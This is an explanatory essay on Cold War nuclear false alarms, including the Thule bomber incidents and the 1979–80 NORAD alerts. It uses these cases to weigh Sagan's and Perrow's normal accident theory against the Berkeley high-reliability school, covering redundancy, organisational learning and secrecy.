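These numbers illustrate the always/never requirement. A military that fears missing an attack will act on a warning from either sensor, while one that fears starting a war by mistake will wait for both. If a tenth of the false alarms had a cause that affected both sensors, the both-sensor rule would let through about 11 false alarms instead of 1.

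Majority voting, which von Neumann proposed for his computer, reduces both false alarms and missed attacks. But it needs three sensors that can all detect the same attack in time, which are hard to provide for missile warning. Radar picks up an ICBM about ten minutes after launch, so waiting for it to confirm a satellite report takes a third of the missile's flight time.

American practice has combined the two rules. One sensor's report could send bomber crews to their aircraft, but officers looked for a second source before going further. This compromise makes sense when the first step does little harm and can be reversed. It helps less with ICBMs, which have no such first step.

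Somebody or something also has to compare the reports. Downer points out that this referee becomes as critical as the most critical equipment it supervises, and that a backup referee would require yet another referee. In 1989, the pilots of a British Midland airliner near Kegworth, England, shut down their good engine instead of the failing one. The 1980 chip fault arose at a later stage than the sensors, so extra satellites or radars could not have prevented it.

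### The bomber over Thule

When the Soviet Union developed ICBMs in the late 1950s, the United States began building a chain of large warning radars, the first at Thule in Greenland. SAC planned to use their warning to get its bombers into the air. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* puts the warning time at 15 minutes or more.

This created a new problem, because if the line from Thule went dead, SAC would not know whether the equipment had broken down or a Soviet bomb had destroyed the base. NORAD therefore installed bomb alarms, sensors that could report the flash of a nuclear explosion before the blast reached them. A command post's display showed green if all was well, yellow if a sensor was out of contact and red if a sensor had detected an explosion.

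SAC added its own backup by keeping a B-52 circling over the base to see whether an attack had begun. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Sagan explains that SAC wanted to be certain of accurate warning and to control its source. The B-52 carried thermonuclear bombs because it belonged to SAC's airborne alert force, which stayed aloft so that a surprise attack could not catch it on the ground.

On the night of 24 November 1961, SAC headquarters lost contact with NORAD and the warning radars. A press account, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U.S. Bombers to Runways*, reports that officers realised at once that the enemy might have destroyed the radars to begin a massive attack. They told SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, and tried to check with air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but those lines were dead too.

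SAC alerted its bases, and B-52 crews started their engines with orders not to take off. Headquarters then radioed a B-52 near Thule, whose crew called the radar station and reported that there had been no attack. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, SAC and NORAD had several telephone and telegraph routes between them, including commercial lines, and people believed these were independent. All of them ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

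The officers' mistaken belief that the circuits were separate left them without a working line and also made the silence seem like stronger evidence of an attack than it was. Suppose there were three routes and each was out of order 1 time in 100. If they were independent, all three would go dead by accident only 1 time in a million, and an officer could reasonably suspect an attack. If they shared a relay station that failed 1 time in 1,000, an accidental silence would be about a thousand times more likely.

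High-reliability theorists can cite the recovery as evidence for their view. The bomber's radio did not depend on Colorado, so it provided an independent check that settled the question before any aircraft took off. Six years later, the same arrangement looked much less safe.

On 21 January 1968, fire broke out in the B-52 on duty near Thule. The pilot prepared for an emergency landing at the base, but the fire got worse and the crew bailed out before anyone could tell SAC. The empty aircraft flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

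Thule had three links with NORAD: direct radio, the bomb alarm and a radio relay through the B-52. If one of the plane's bombs had produced a nuclear explosion close enough to the base, the bomb alarm would have shown red and the other two links would have gone dead. Officers expected to see exactly this after a Soviet attack on the radar. Sagan writes that nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined that an accident could produce the same signals. The White House would have found it especially hard to work out the truth, because the map of bomber routes that the President had approved showed no flight near Thule.

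The bomb alarms had already given false confirmation once. When a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States in November 1965, every alarm in the area should have turned yellow. Circuit errors turned two alarms in different cities red, as if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout. The federal Office of Emergency Planning put its command centre on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

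The 1968 crash could have led to war only if it had caused a nuclear explosion and officers had then misread the evidence and persuaded the President to act on it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation says engineers could not guarantee at the time that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives would not set off the nuclear part. Four bombs detonated in the crash without a nuclear explosion, but one crash is limited evidence of safety. If there had been a nuclear explosion, the radars in Alaska and Britain could have shown that no missiles were on the way, because planners had designed them to overlap with Thule's coverage of the Soviet Union. No other bomb alarm would have reported an explosion either. War was probably unlikely even in that case, but an aircraft that SAC had sent there to prevent false conclusions would have caused the false confirmation of an attack.

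A crash was foreseeable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 accidents involving Air Force aircraft and nuclear weapons between February 1950 and January 1968. Normal accident theory predicts that an organisation may still overlook what such a crash would do to its alarms, because neither the people who fly bombers nor the people who maintain alarms are responsible for how the two interact.

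### Sagan's three ways for backups to backfire

Sagan generalized from Thule and similar cases in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites, but Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He described three ways this might happen, in passages reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*.

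The first is common-mode failure. An extra part can introduce a new way for everything to fail at once. Downer illustrates this with a hypothetical aircraft that can fly on one engine but has deliberately unreliable engines. Each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent with one engine, 2.8 per cent with two, 3.0 per cent with three and 3.9 per cent with four. Beyond two engines, the added risk of an explosion outweighs the added protection against losing all power. Boeing used the same kind of analysis, with far better engines, to conclude that its 777 would be safer with two than with more. Adding guards carries a similar risk, because each new recruit increases the chance of having an insider who helps the attackers.

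Sagan's second mechanism is "social shirking", in which people do a job less carefully because they expect somebody else to do it. This can happen with spare people, unlike spare engines, because people know about one another. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking helps explain the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the reviews that missed the mistake. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper that builds on Sagan's article, shows that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one if each member relies too much on the others.

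People may also respond to a safeguard by taking more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, worried that cold weather would stiffen the first seal. Four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold stiffened too.

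Some other explanations of the *Challenger* decision emphasise political pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead emphasises rules and habits that had gradually made a known problem seem acceptable. Sagan argues that neither explanation fully shows why the managers dropped their objection that night. The managers' testimony supports him, since one of them recalled reasoning that the second seal would hold if the first did not. But his explanation is compatible with Vaughan's, because the managers had learned from official procedures to count the second seal as a backup.

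Overcompensation may be the most worrying of the three for nuclear warning. A government that trusts its satellites because it also has radar may feel safe adopting launch on warning or allowing less time for checking. The second sensor would then speed up the force's response without making it safer. Sagan's examples do not show that any government has reasoned this way, but SAC's plan to launch its bombers on warning did depend on confidence in the new radars.

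### How much should these effects worry us?

Sagan showed that redundancy can backfire, but not that it usually does. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts the warning and adds to it, citing some evidence that when American nuclear plants needed more guards quickly after 2001, existing guards worked longer hours and new ones received less training. But Bunn points out that nobody had data on how strong these effects were, and that Sagan's results depended on the numbers he assumed.

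In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. Bunn changed the model slightly, so that each additional guard lowers the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The force is then most effective with five guards, at about 92 per cent, and never becomes useless. If the reduction is only 5 per cent, adding guards soon brings the force close to 100 per cent. Bunn considers the gradual decline more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces and evidently do not find them useless.

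More guards can also make some protections possible. A small force may not have enough guards to keep two together wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. A traitor who would be a serious problem among five defenders may make little difference among twenty. Bunn recommends measuring these effects in exercises with mock attackers, run by people outside the guard force.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation of a guard force. Common-mode failure made additional guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire. The simulation helps explain how the mechanisms interact, but it cannot establish how strong they are in real organisations, because it was built on Sagan's hypotheses and used little data. Ghaffarzadegan also reports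 a more basic objection from the risk analyst George Apostolakis, who doubts that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard may not be able to do the whole job alone.

That objection has less force for warning sensors, because a satellite can detect a missile launch without help from a radar. Shirking is a risk only among the people who read the sensors. Moorestown's failure to correct the Laredo report in 1962 fits the pattern, although we do not know why its operators stayed silent. But the Berkeley group found that aircraft carrier crews checked one another's settings, so shirking is not inevitable.

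Independent checks have also exposed false alarms, as the B-52's radio did in 1961. In November 1979, officers found that neither the radars nor the satellites had detected any missiles, and they dismissed an apparent mass attack within minutes. These checks worked because they did not share the fault that caused the alarm. Downer calls a system "functionally diverse" if its backups rely on different inputs, as when an aircraft measures its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation. Warning satellites and radars also rely on different inputs, because satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine and radars detect echoes from the missile. A second analyst or an AI program that reads the same satellite data is a much weaker check, because it will be wrong whenever the data are misleading.

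Even backups of different design are never completely independent. Downer reports experiments in which they were safer than identical backups, but less safe than independent ones would have been. Engineers tend to share ideas about what counts as normal conditions, so the same unusual event may defeat several designs at once. The 1962 and 1979 alarms show that one way to judge a proposed backup is to look for faults it would share with the equipment it is supposed to check, rather than just count the backups.

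### Removing the hazard instead

Leveson and colleagues agree with Perrow and Sagan about the limits of redundancy, but fault them for treating it as the main way to make a system safer. Backups protect against random failures of parts, but not against design mistakes, which every copy will share. Leveson and colleagues think most accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems do not come from random failures, and they rank backups among the least effective and most expensive forms of protection.

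They recommend removing the hazard where possible, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. Designers can also cut unnecessary complexity, separate parts that do not need to affect one another, and install interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous sequence of actions. Simple measures such as colour coding and plugs that fit only the right socket reduce wiring errors, and might have prevented the one at Volk Field. None of these measures requires another layer of equipment for operators to understand in an emergency.

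SAC could have made the Thule mission safer just as simply, by sending an aircraft without bombs. Its crew would have had the same radio and the same view of the base. A crash would still have cut one link, but it could not have turned the bomb alarm red. The danger arose because the same aircraft served as both a lookout and part of a force ready to attack.

Warhead design is another example. After the crash, engineers at Sandia found a way to make a bomb fail safely in a fire. Barriers isolate the detonators from stray electricity and open only for a signal unlike any that would occur by accident. Other essential parts are built to stop working before heat can destroy the barriers, so a burning bomb disables itself. Engineers at Sandia and Los Alamos also recommended explosives that are much harder to set off by accident. The first bombs with both improvements entered service in 1979. The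 barriers add parts, so the design is not simpler in every way, but it no longer depends on every safety switch surviving the accident.

These examples weaken the claim that efforts to make a complex system safer will only make it more complex. They do less damage to Perrow's wider position, since he also advised simplifying dangerous systems and loosening their coupling. The harder problem is that the military often wants the very features that make a nuclear force hazardous. A nuclear-armed bomber in the air can crash, but it is safe from a surprise attack on its base. Civilian officials ended the airborne alert in 1968, after the series of crashes, but SAC kept planning to fly nuclear-armed B-52s over the Thule radar in future crises.

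## Did the organisations learn from their false alerts?

High-reliability theorists would expect an organisation to drop a practice like SAC's armed flights over Thule after an accident. Sagan expected leaders to blame somebody junior, keep the details quiet and carry on much as before. The false alerts of 1979 and 1980 are a better test than Thule, because declassified records show what officials told one another as well as the public.

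Sagan found that American forces repeated some of the risky practices of 1962 when they went on worldwide alert in October 1973. The Nixon administration feared that the Soviet Union would send troops into the Arab-Israeli war. One incident closely resembled the alarm at Volk Field. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, mechanics repairing a klaxon at Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, but the duty officer realised the alarm was false and recalled them before any took off. A wiring fault had caused the earlier alarm, so fixing that fault would not have prevented this one. But eleven years later, an accidental klaxon could still send crews to their bombers when they had good reason to believe the alarm was real.

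### The simulated attack of November 1979

In the autumn of 1979 the warning system produced two serious false alarms in just over five weeks. On 3 October a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon called William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 4 a.m. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom recalls wondering how to use the four or five minutes that remained.

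On the morning of 9 November, displays at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Forden reports in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Minuteman launch crews received a preliminary warning and that at least ten fighters took off. The President's emergency command aircraft also took off, but the President was not aboard.

In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on an explanation that Defence Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Jimmy Carter. A simulated attack had got into the live warning display, and the system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing, and officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within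 a minute. Brown wrote that they had settled the matter in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the data to NORAD's formal judgement.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing new computers with attack software when the data crossed into the live display for reasons nobody could explain. It calls newspaper reports that somebody had loaded the wrong tape a distortion. Investigators spent four months on the problem but could not reproduce it. In a letter published by the Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

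NORAD officers told Senator Hart that before the false alert they had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request had failed for lack of funds. Like the engineer who wrote the memo before Three Mile Island, they had identified the problem but could not get their organisation to act.

### Was it the same failure as in 1962?

The radar operators at Moorestown in October 1962 knew they were running a test tape but confused it with a passing satellite. The officers in 1979 did not know their screens were showing a simulation, and no real object added to the confusion. The two failures differed in that better notice of passing satellites would have helped in 1962 but not in 1979.

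However, in both cases people ran a simulation on equipment that was also watching for a real attack. Separate test equipment would have prevented both alarms, so they can reasonably be called the same failure repeated. The organisation would also have found it hard to learn from the first alarm, because the official report on the emergency radars had mentioned no false warnings. Sagan predicted this kind of faulty reporting. The rejected request for a test computer is stronger evidence for his view than the similarity between the two alarms, because it shows that the organisation left a known hazard in place, whether or not anybody remembered Moorestown.

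Later events were less favourable to Sagan. Brown assured Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence. The rule forbade connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases in which test data passed as real, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the first, the computer at a new radar station mistook a simulated target for a real one. In the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position.

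But nobody launched any aircraft this time. Before the second test, the organisers had given all participants 72 hours' notice, turned on warning lights to mark the data as a test and opened a telephone line between the command posts. Staff recognised both errors immediately. NORAD had not stopped the mistake from recurring, but it had learned how to make it harmless. A week later, Hartinger still wrote that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

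### The faulty chip of June 1980

The next false alarms came from a failed chip that replaced zeros with twos in NORAD's messages. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the first sign of trouble came on 28 May. For six seconds, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the Pentagon's alternate command post showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, and NORAD began looking for the cause.

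At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Within two minutes, SAC's duty officer sent the bomber crews to start their engines. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 ICBMs. Twelve minutes after the first warning, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and later 220 that had supposedly landed. Officers soon concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the command posts were seeing different numbers, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce.

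Even so, the episode lasted 33 minutes. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified records, notes that NORAD had reported no attack by 2.28, according to NORAD's own chronology. The Pentagon duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference at 2.49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off as a result. Hart and Goldwater accepted that the officer had called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The 2023 reconstruction finds this too generous and argues that the officer followed the checklist instead of using judgement. The criticism seems fair, since the procedure launched an aircraft after officers had stopped believing the warning.

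The best-known story about these alerts probably belongs to the same night. Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say it was a false alarm. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which would place the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because the November alert happened during the morning, not overnight. If the rest of Gates's account is right, a warning that the command posts had already recognised as false nearly reached the President. But he was retelling Brzezinski's story and evidently mixed up the two incidents, so the details may be unreliable.

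After 3 June, NORAD installed software to catch the error if it came back. It then ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault. On 6 June the fault reappeared and the new software missed it. SAC's crews started their engines again, although by then everyone knew the system was producing false warnings. SAC stayed on alert for 13 minutes after the duty officers' conference ended.

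The response to the second alarm showed some improvement, however. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers handled it without a threat assessment conference, and the airborne command posts stayed on the ground. SAC's duty officer was still under orders to alert the crews at any sign of missiles, so the order was more at fault than the officer.

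### The repairs

The military then made more fundamental changes. Hart and Goldwater described most of them. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, gave the cost of the test centre.

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| NORAD tested software on the live system | A separate test centre, costing $16 million, began work in September 1980 |
| Routine line checks looked like attack warnings | NORAD gave them a different format |
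| NORAD could not see what it was sending | A new display showed outgoing messages, and an alarm sounded if one reported an attack |
| SAC acted on NORAD's data alone | Its duty officer normally had to compare them with data direct from the sensors |
| Command posts had to arrange a call to compare displays | They kept a voice line open |

These repairs support high-reliability theory. Replacing the chip would have cured the immediate fault, but the military also investigated why one bad chip could alarm several command posts. The new message format removed a hazard without adding another backup. The test centre was approved in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. According to the National Security Archive, Blair found that warning failures continued after 1980 but no longer led to alert measures.

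Sagan's supporters can reply that the money for a test centre came only after an embarrassing failure. Forden complains that officials kept solving the "last problem" while complex organisations found new ways to fail. Progress was much slower on weaknesses that had not yet caused a public scandal. GAO reports had called for a more reliable power supply for NORAD's computers since 1978. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) told Congress that an uninterruptible supply would not be ready until November 1985.

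The history of warhead safety is similar. Sandia's engineers designed much safer weapons after the bomber crashes of the 1960s, but older weapons that did not meet the 1968 safety standards stayed on quick-reaction alert until 1990. *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review of Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, says that secrecy often denied the engineers the information they needed. A document Schlosser obtained lists at least 1,200 weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The engineers behaved as high-reliability theorists would hope, but the organisations around them were closer to what Sagan predicted.

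### Blame and secrecy

Sagan objected that defence officials blamed a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape when the real weakness was in the design of the command system. GAO largely agreed about the cause, calling the November and June failures preventable and tracing them to faulty procedures and too few software checks on outgoing warnings.

Officials were also not fully candid with outsiders. Brown suggested telling Congress, the press and allies that the November incident had been "completely contained within the command and control community", although he mentioned in the same memo that fighters had taken off. The State Department told NATO allies in a briefing that an earlier alert had caused the fighters to launch, but Sagan found that there had been no such alert. In June, Brzezinski sent Carter a short summary that could serve as a press release "if the incident leaks" (Brzezinski,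 1980, *Missile Warning Incident*).

After the November alert, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a message, since published by the National Security Archive, complaining that there should be "no errors in such matters". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as propaganda and recommended a sharp reply, partly because he feared the Soviets would build public support for a major investigation. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought Brezhnev had reason to worry. He wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the "complacency" about them disturbed him.

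Officials were more honest with one another than with the public, at least by June 1980. Brown told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that the false alarms had weakened his confidence in NORAD's computers. He wanted the department to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the problem with as little publicity as possible. An organisation can learn in private while misleading the public, but the secrecy made it harder for outsiders to check whether the repairs were good enough.

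### Would human safeguards always work?

Brown told Carter that some other malfunction might one day produce another false warning. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) explained that a warning system had to be partly automatic to be fast enough to be useful, and that its automatic parts would sometimes mislead. But he was confident that the people reading the displays would catch every false alert, and saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

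Both sides can claim Brown's position, though they disagree over the words "no chance". Brown agreed with Perrow that a complex warning system will produce unforeseen errors, and with the Berkeley group that trained people with independent sources of information can stop those errors from becoming disasters.

The record up to June 1980 was good. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD had judged all of them to be false. Seven more between October 1979 and June 1980 bring the total to 14. But if officers had a one in ten chance of believing any given false warning, they would still have about a 23 per cent chance of judging 14 in a row correctly. Also, none of the alarms of 1979 and 1980 came during a military confrontation with Moscow. Sagan argued that officers might have reacted more strongly during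 such a confrontation, or if Soviet missile tests had happened to coincide with a false warning.

Officers who have seen many false alarms learn to distrust their displays, which makes them less likely to help start a war by accident. Brown also worried that this experience could lead them to ignore a real attack, and he told Carter he was determined to prevent that.

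## How did high-reliability scholars answer Sagan?

Sagan took episodes like these as evidence for normal accident theory. High-reliability scholars answered in 1994, when the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a symposium on his book. Todd La Porte of the Berkeley group opened it with "A Strawman Speaks Up". Perrow followed with his favourable review, La Porte and Gene Rochlin wrote a rejoinder to Perrow, and Sagan closed the symposium with "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability".

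Bourrier's *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organizations Project* (2011) summarises the exchange. She wrote it partly as a tribute to La Porte, so it may favour his side. She credits Sagan with launching the debate because he was the first to present the two bodies of work as competitors, calling one optimistic and the other pessimistic. In a longer version, *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (2011), she concludes that he probably did not invent the disagreement, since the Berkeley researchers were already arguing with Perrow in their own papers. In 1988 Karlene Roberts provocatively wrote that Perrow, a sociologist, had an engineer's view of these organisations.

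### Did anyone hold the theory Sagan attacked?

In his title, La Porte accuses Sagan of refuting a position that nobody had taken. According to Mascini (1998), in *Risky Information*, the contributors argued rigorously over whether Sagan had stated high-reliability theory correctly. The complaint has some basis, because Sagan combined the Berkeley studies with books by other scholars and treated them all as one school. These books included *Averting Catastrophe* (1986) by Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse and *Searching for Safety* (1988) by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky.

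High-reliability scholars disagreed about trial and error, which Wildavsky argued was the best way to manage risk. The Berkeley group was reluctant to follow him because it studied organisations in which a single error could destroy a whole industry. Yet Sagan's table of predictions lists learning by trial and error among the beliefs of high-reliability theorists. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since the Berkeley group also admired crews that learned from small mistakes. Still, La Porte had good reason to object if readers took Wildavsky's doctrine for his own.

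The table also attributes to these theorists the belief that safety comes first, which is too simple. Rochlin's criteria required an organisation to combine very few failures with a high level of service. He and his colleagues had seen carriers sail with more aircraft than was safest, so they would not have been surprised that SAC sometimes put readiness ahead of safety.

The other four entries in the table are fair. The Berkeley papers do attribute good safety records in large part to overlapping checks, local authority, a shared culture and constant training. Other readers also understood the research as Sagan did. Leveson and colleagues, citing a 1993 paper by Weick and Roberts, understand high-reliability scholars to claim that organisations can avoid system accidents by creating the right behaviour and attitudes. Sagan may still have stated the theory more neatly and confidently than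 its founders would have liked.

### Did the Berkeley group promise anything?

High-reliability scholars also replied that the Berkeley group had described a few unusual organisations and never promised that anyone could make others equally safe. As Rochlin put it in 1996, "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there". Bourrier compares the group, which meant its high-reliability label for very few organisations, with Perrow, who applied his theory to very few accidents.

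Rochlin had already called that label both necessary and unfortunate in 1993, a year before the symposium, so he did not invent his doubts there to escape Sagan's criticism. The group needed a name for organisations that differed so clearly from those most scholars had studied. But the one it chose implied a fixed standard, so he preferred "reliability-seeking", or "reliability-enhancing" from the public's point of view. He also warned that scholars had no agreed meaning for "reliable", so it was dangerous to assume that they were all discussing the same thing.

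But the group also hoped to go beyond description, and one of its six research subjects was whether its findings could yield principles for designing organisations, and even the technology itself, so that regulators could easily inspect them. Bourrier calls design one of La Porte's obsessions. La Porte was willing to discuss it with managers, but he thought academics should develop knowledge and leave managers to apply it. Many managers did, and some companies now want the high-reliability label mainly for their public image.

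If the findings apply only to the organisations the researchers selected, failures at SAC cannot count as evidence against them. But the findings also give no reason to think that a nuclear force is safe, or that it would become safer by copying an aircraft carrier's practices. Sagan wanted to know whether governments could rely on good organisation to prevent an accidental nuclear war. A purely descriptive account avoids his criticism by leaving that question open.

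### Does the research continue Perrow's work or contradict it?

La Porte denied that his group was competing with Perrow, and asked readers to treat its research as a follow-up to *Normal Accidents*. The history partly supports him. He and Perrow had both worked for the presidential commission on Three Mile Island, and the Berkeley project began two or three years after Perrow's book came out. The project's founders had concluded from the existing literature that organisations like aircraft carriers were bound to fail sooner or later, so they were surprised by these organisations' good records.

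Perrow did not accept that high-reliability theory grew out of his own. The group's early writing suggests that he had a point. Rochlin and colleagues opened their 1987 article on aircraft carriers by citing recent studies which concluded that most such organisations "will fail spectacularly at some point", then described one that had not. Weick later recalled, in a passage reproduced in *Organizing for Reliability*, that Perrow's proposal "encouraged counterpoint".

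The two theories are compatible if each is limited to its more modest claim. Perrow may be right that every complex, tightly coupled system will eventually have a system accident, and La Porte may be right that some organisations have far fewer accidents than others. Good management would then delay an accident but not rule it out. The length of that delay matters a great deal when one accident could kill millions of people.

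The two theories do conflict over how to prevent accidents. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, identifies two disagreements, over whether an organisation can combine central and local control and over how far it can rely on backups. La Porte's reply therefore holds on whether accidents are inevitable in the long run, but not on these practical questions.

### Is a caught error a success?

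Defenders of high-reliability theory can argue that Sagan's incidents show reliability at work, because every organisation makes mistakes and a reliable one catches them, as the American forces did. This argument is persuasive for the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when officers checked the displays against data from satellites and radars. The organisation maintained those systems for that purpose, and they would have been available on another day. The argument is much less persuasive for the Tampa warning of 1962, which no safeguard showed to be false in time.

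The reply also fits badly with high-reliability theory's own advice. A carrier officer who took a near-collision as proof that the deck was safe would lack the preoccupation with failure that Weick and his colleagues praised. By this standard, Harold Brown was right to call the June 1980 alarms "very serious", but he should not have told the President in the same period that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable mistake.

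### What can observers see that archives cannot show?

The Berkeley researchers had watched people work, while Perrow and Sagan relied mainly on documents written after something had gone wrong. Bourrier thinks one of the best results of the controversy was that both sides then had to attend to method. Roberts gave one of the few descriptions of how the carrier study worked. Over three years, three senior researchers went to sea on the two ships for five to ten days at a time. They spread out, so one might work on the deck while another observed the bridge and a third learned from the tower how to launch and recover aircraft. When the pace allowed, they typed up their notes every few hours.

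The three researchers separated partly to reduce individual bias. This was a sensible precaution, but it does not protect against a bias that all three share, just as two radars cannot correct each other if the same event misleads both. Perrow charged that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. La Porte had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps, which must have helped him understand a flight deck and may also have made him sympathetic to the people on it. The group also needed its hosts' trust to get aboard. Perrow had identified a real risk of bias, though that risk does not show that any particular finding was wrong. The group made the charge harder to settle by publishing little about its methods.

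A later study by Bourrier better shows the value of fieldwork. *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) compares how two plants handled scheduled shutdowns, when crews refuel the reactor and carry out hundreds of repairs and tests to a tight timetable. Some cooling equipment has to keep running throughout, so maintenance crews may not touch anything without the operators' permission. This caused friction at every plant she studied. Maintenance crews thought they were doing the real work and deserved more help, while operators saw each repair as a disturbance.

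One plant dealt with the problem through a planning centre of almost 100 people, which prepared the permissions and updated the schedule every day of the year. She found very little friction there. The other plant had a planning staff of 37 and left the two groups to argue things out face to face, which both found difficult but necessary. An accident investigator would probably never have learned about either arrangement, because no accident had occurred.

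Her results are also awkward for high-reliability theory. At a French plant she had studied earlier, the groups of workers shared little training or outlook, and managers recognised the workers' skills only tacitly. Workers filled gaps in the written procedures themselves, partly to protect their autonomy. The plant still had an impressive safety record. If plants with such different habits can all run safely, the habits the Berkeley group saw on the carriers may be one of several routes to reliability.

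Fieldwork cannot replace archives for the events Sagan studied. Researchers can no longer watch the radar crews of October 1962, and secrecy would make it hard to place an independent observer in a warning centre during the next crisis. Even on a carrier, a researcher who spends ten days aboard can learn how people catch ordinary errors but is unlikely to see the rare combination of failures that Perrow had in mind.

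### Interests and power

In the title of his reply, Sagan called for a political theory, which suggests he thought the Berkeley group had neglected politics within organisations. People in an organisation have their own interests, and some have the power to protect them at the expense of safety. The researchers could watch a crew cooperate for years without seeing what its leaders would do after an embarrassing failure.

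The sociologist Lee Clarke had already attacked the theory's optimism in a 1993 essay, "Drs. Pangloss and Strangelove Meet Organizational Theory". Pangloss is the philosopher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best despite repeated disasters, and Strangelove is a presidential adviser in Stanley Kubrick's film about a nuclear war that nobody in Washington ordered. The comparison with Pangloss is unfair because the researchers did report problems, including a ship running aground and crews sent to sea with too little training. It is fairer as a criticism of their decision to study only successful organisations.

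Mascini tested part of Sagan's argument using 208 reports of accidents and near-accidents, written between 1990 and 1995 by employees of a large factory that produced a source of energy and basic chemicals. He chose reports that blamed or excused somebody and scored how harsh each one was. Employees were mildest about people in their own unit and harshest about people in other parts of the organisation. They were also harsher when an event had left no visible damage or injury, which Mascini attributes to the colleague being less likely to be held to account. These two factors and the difference in rank between the two people explained about 41 per cent of the variation in harshness.

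Some of the reports show how this happened. After a worker cut himself on glass in a scrap box, a supervisor wrote that the light was limited and the worker had not expected glass. A more senior employee wrote that searching the scrap boxes was forbidden. Another employee blamed a lack of protective gloves on the "negligence/laziness" of a different shift, and became less popular when that shift found out who had written the report.

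Mascini concludes that his findings support normal accident theory and weaken the evidence for high-reliability theory. They support Sagan's claim that interests distort what organisations learn, but they support Perrow's argument much less, because none of them depends on complexity or tight coupling. Hopkins found the same difficulty in Sagan's additions to normal accident theory. La Porte could also reply that nobody had called this factory a high-reliability organisation.

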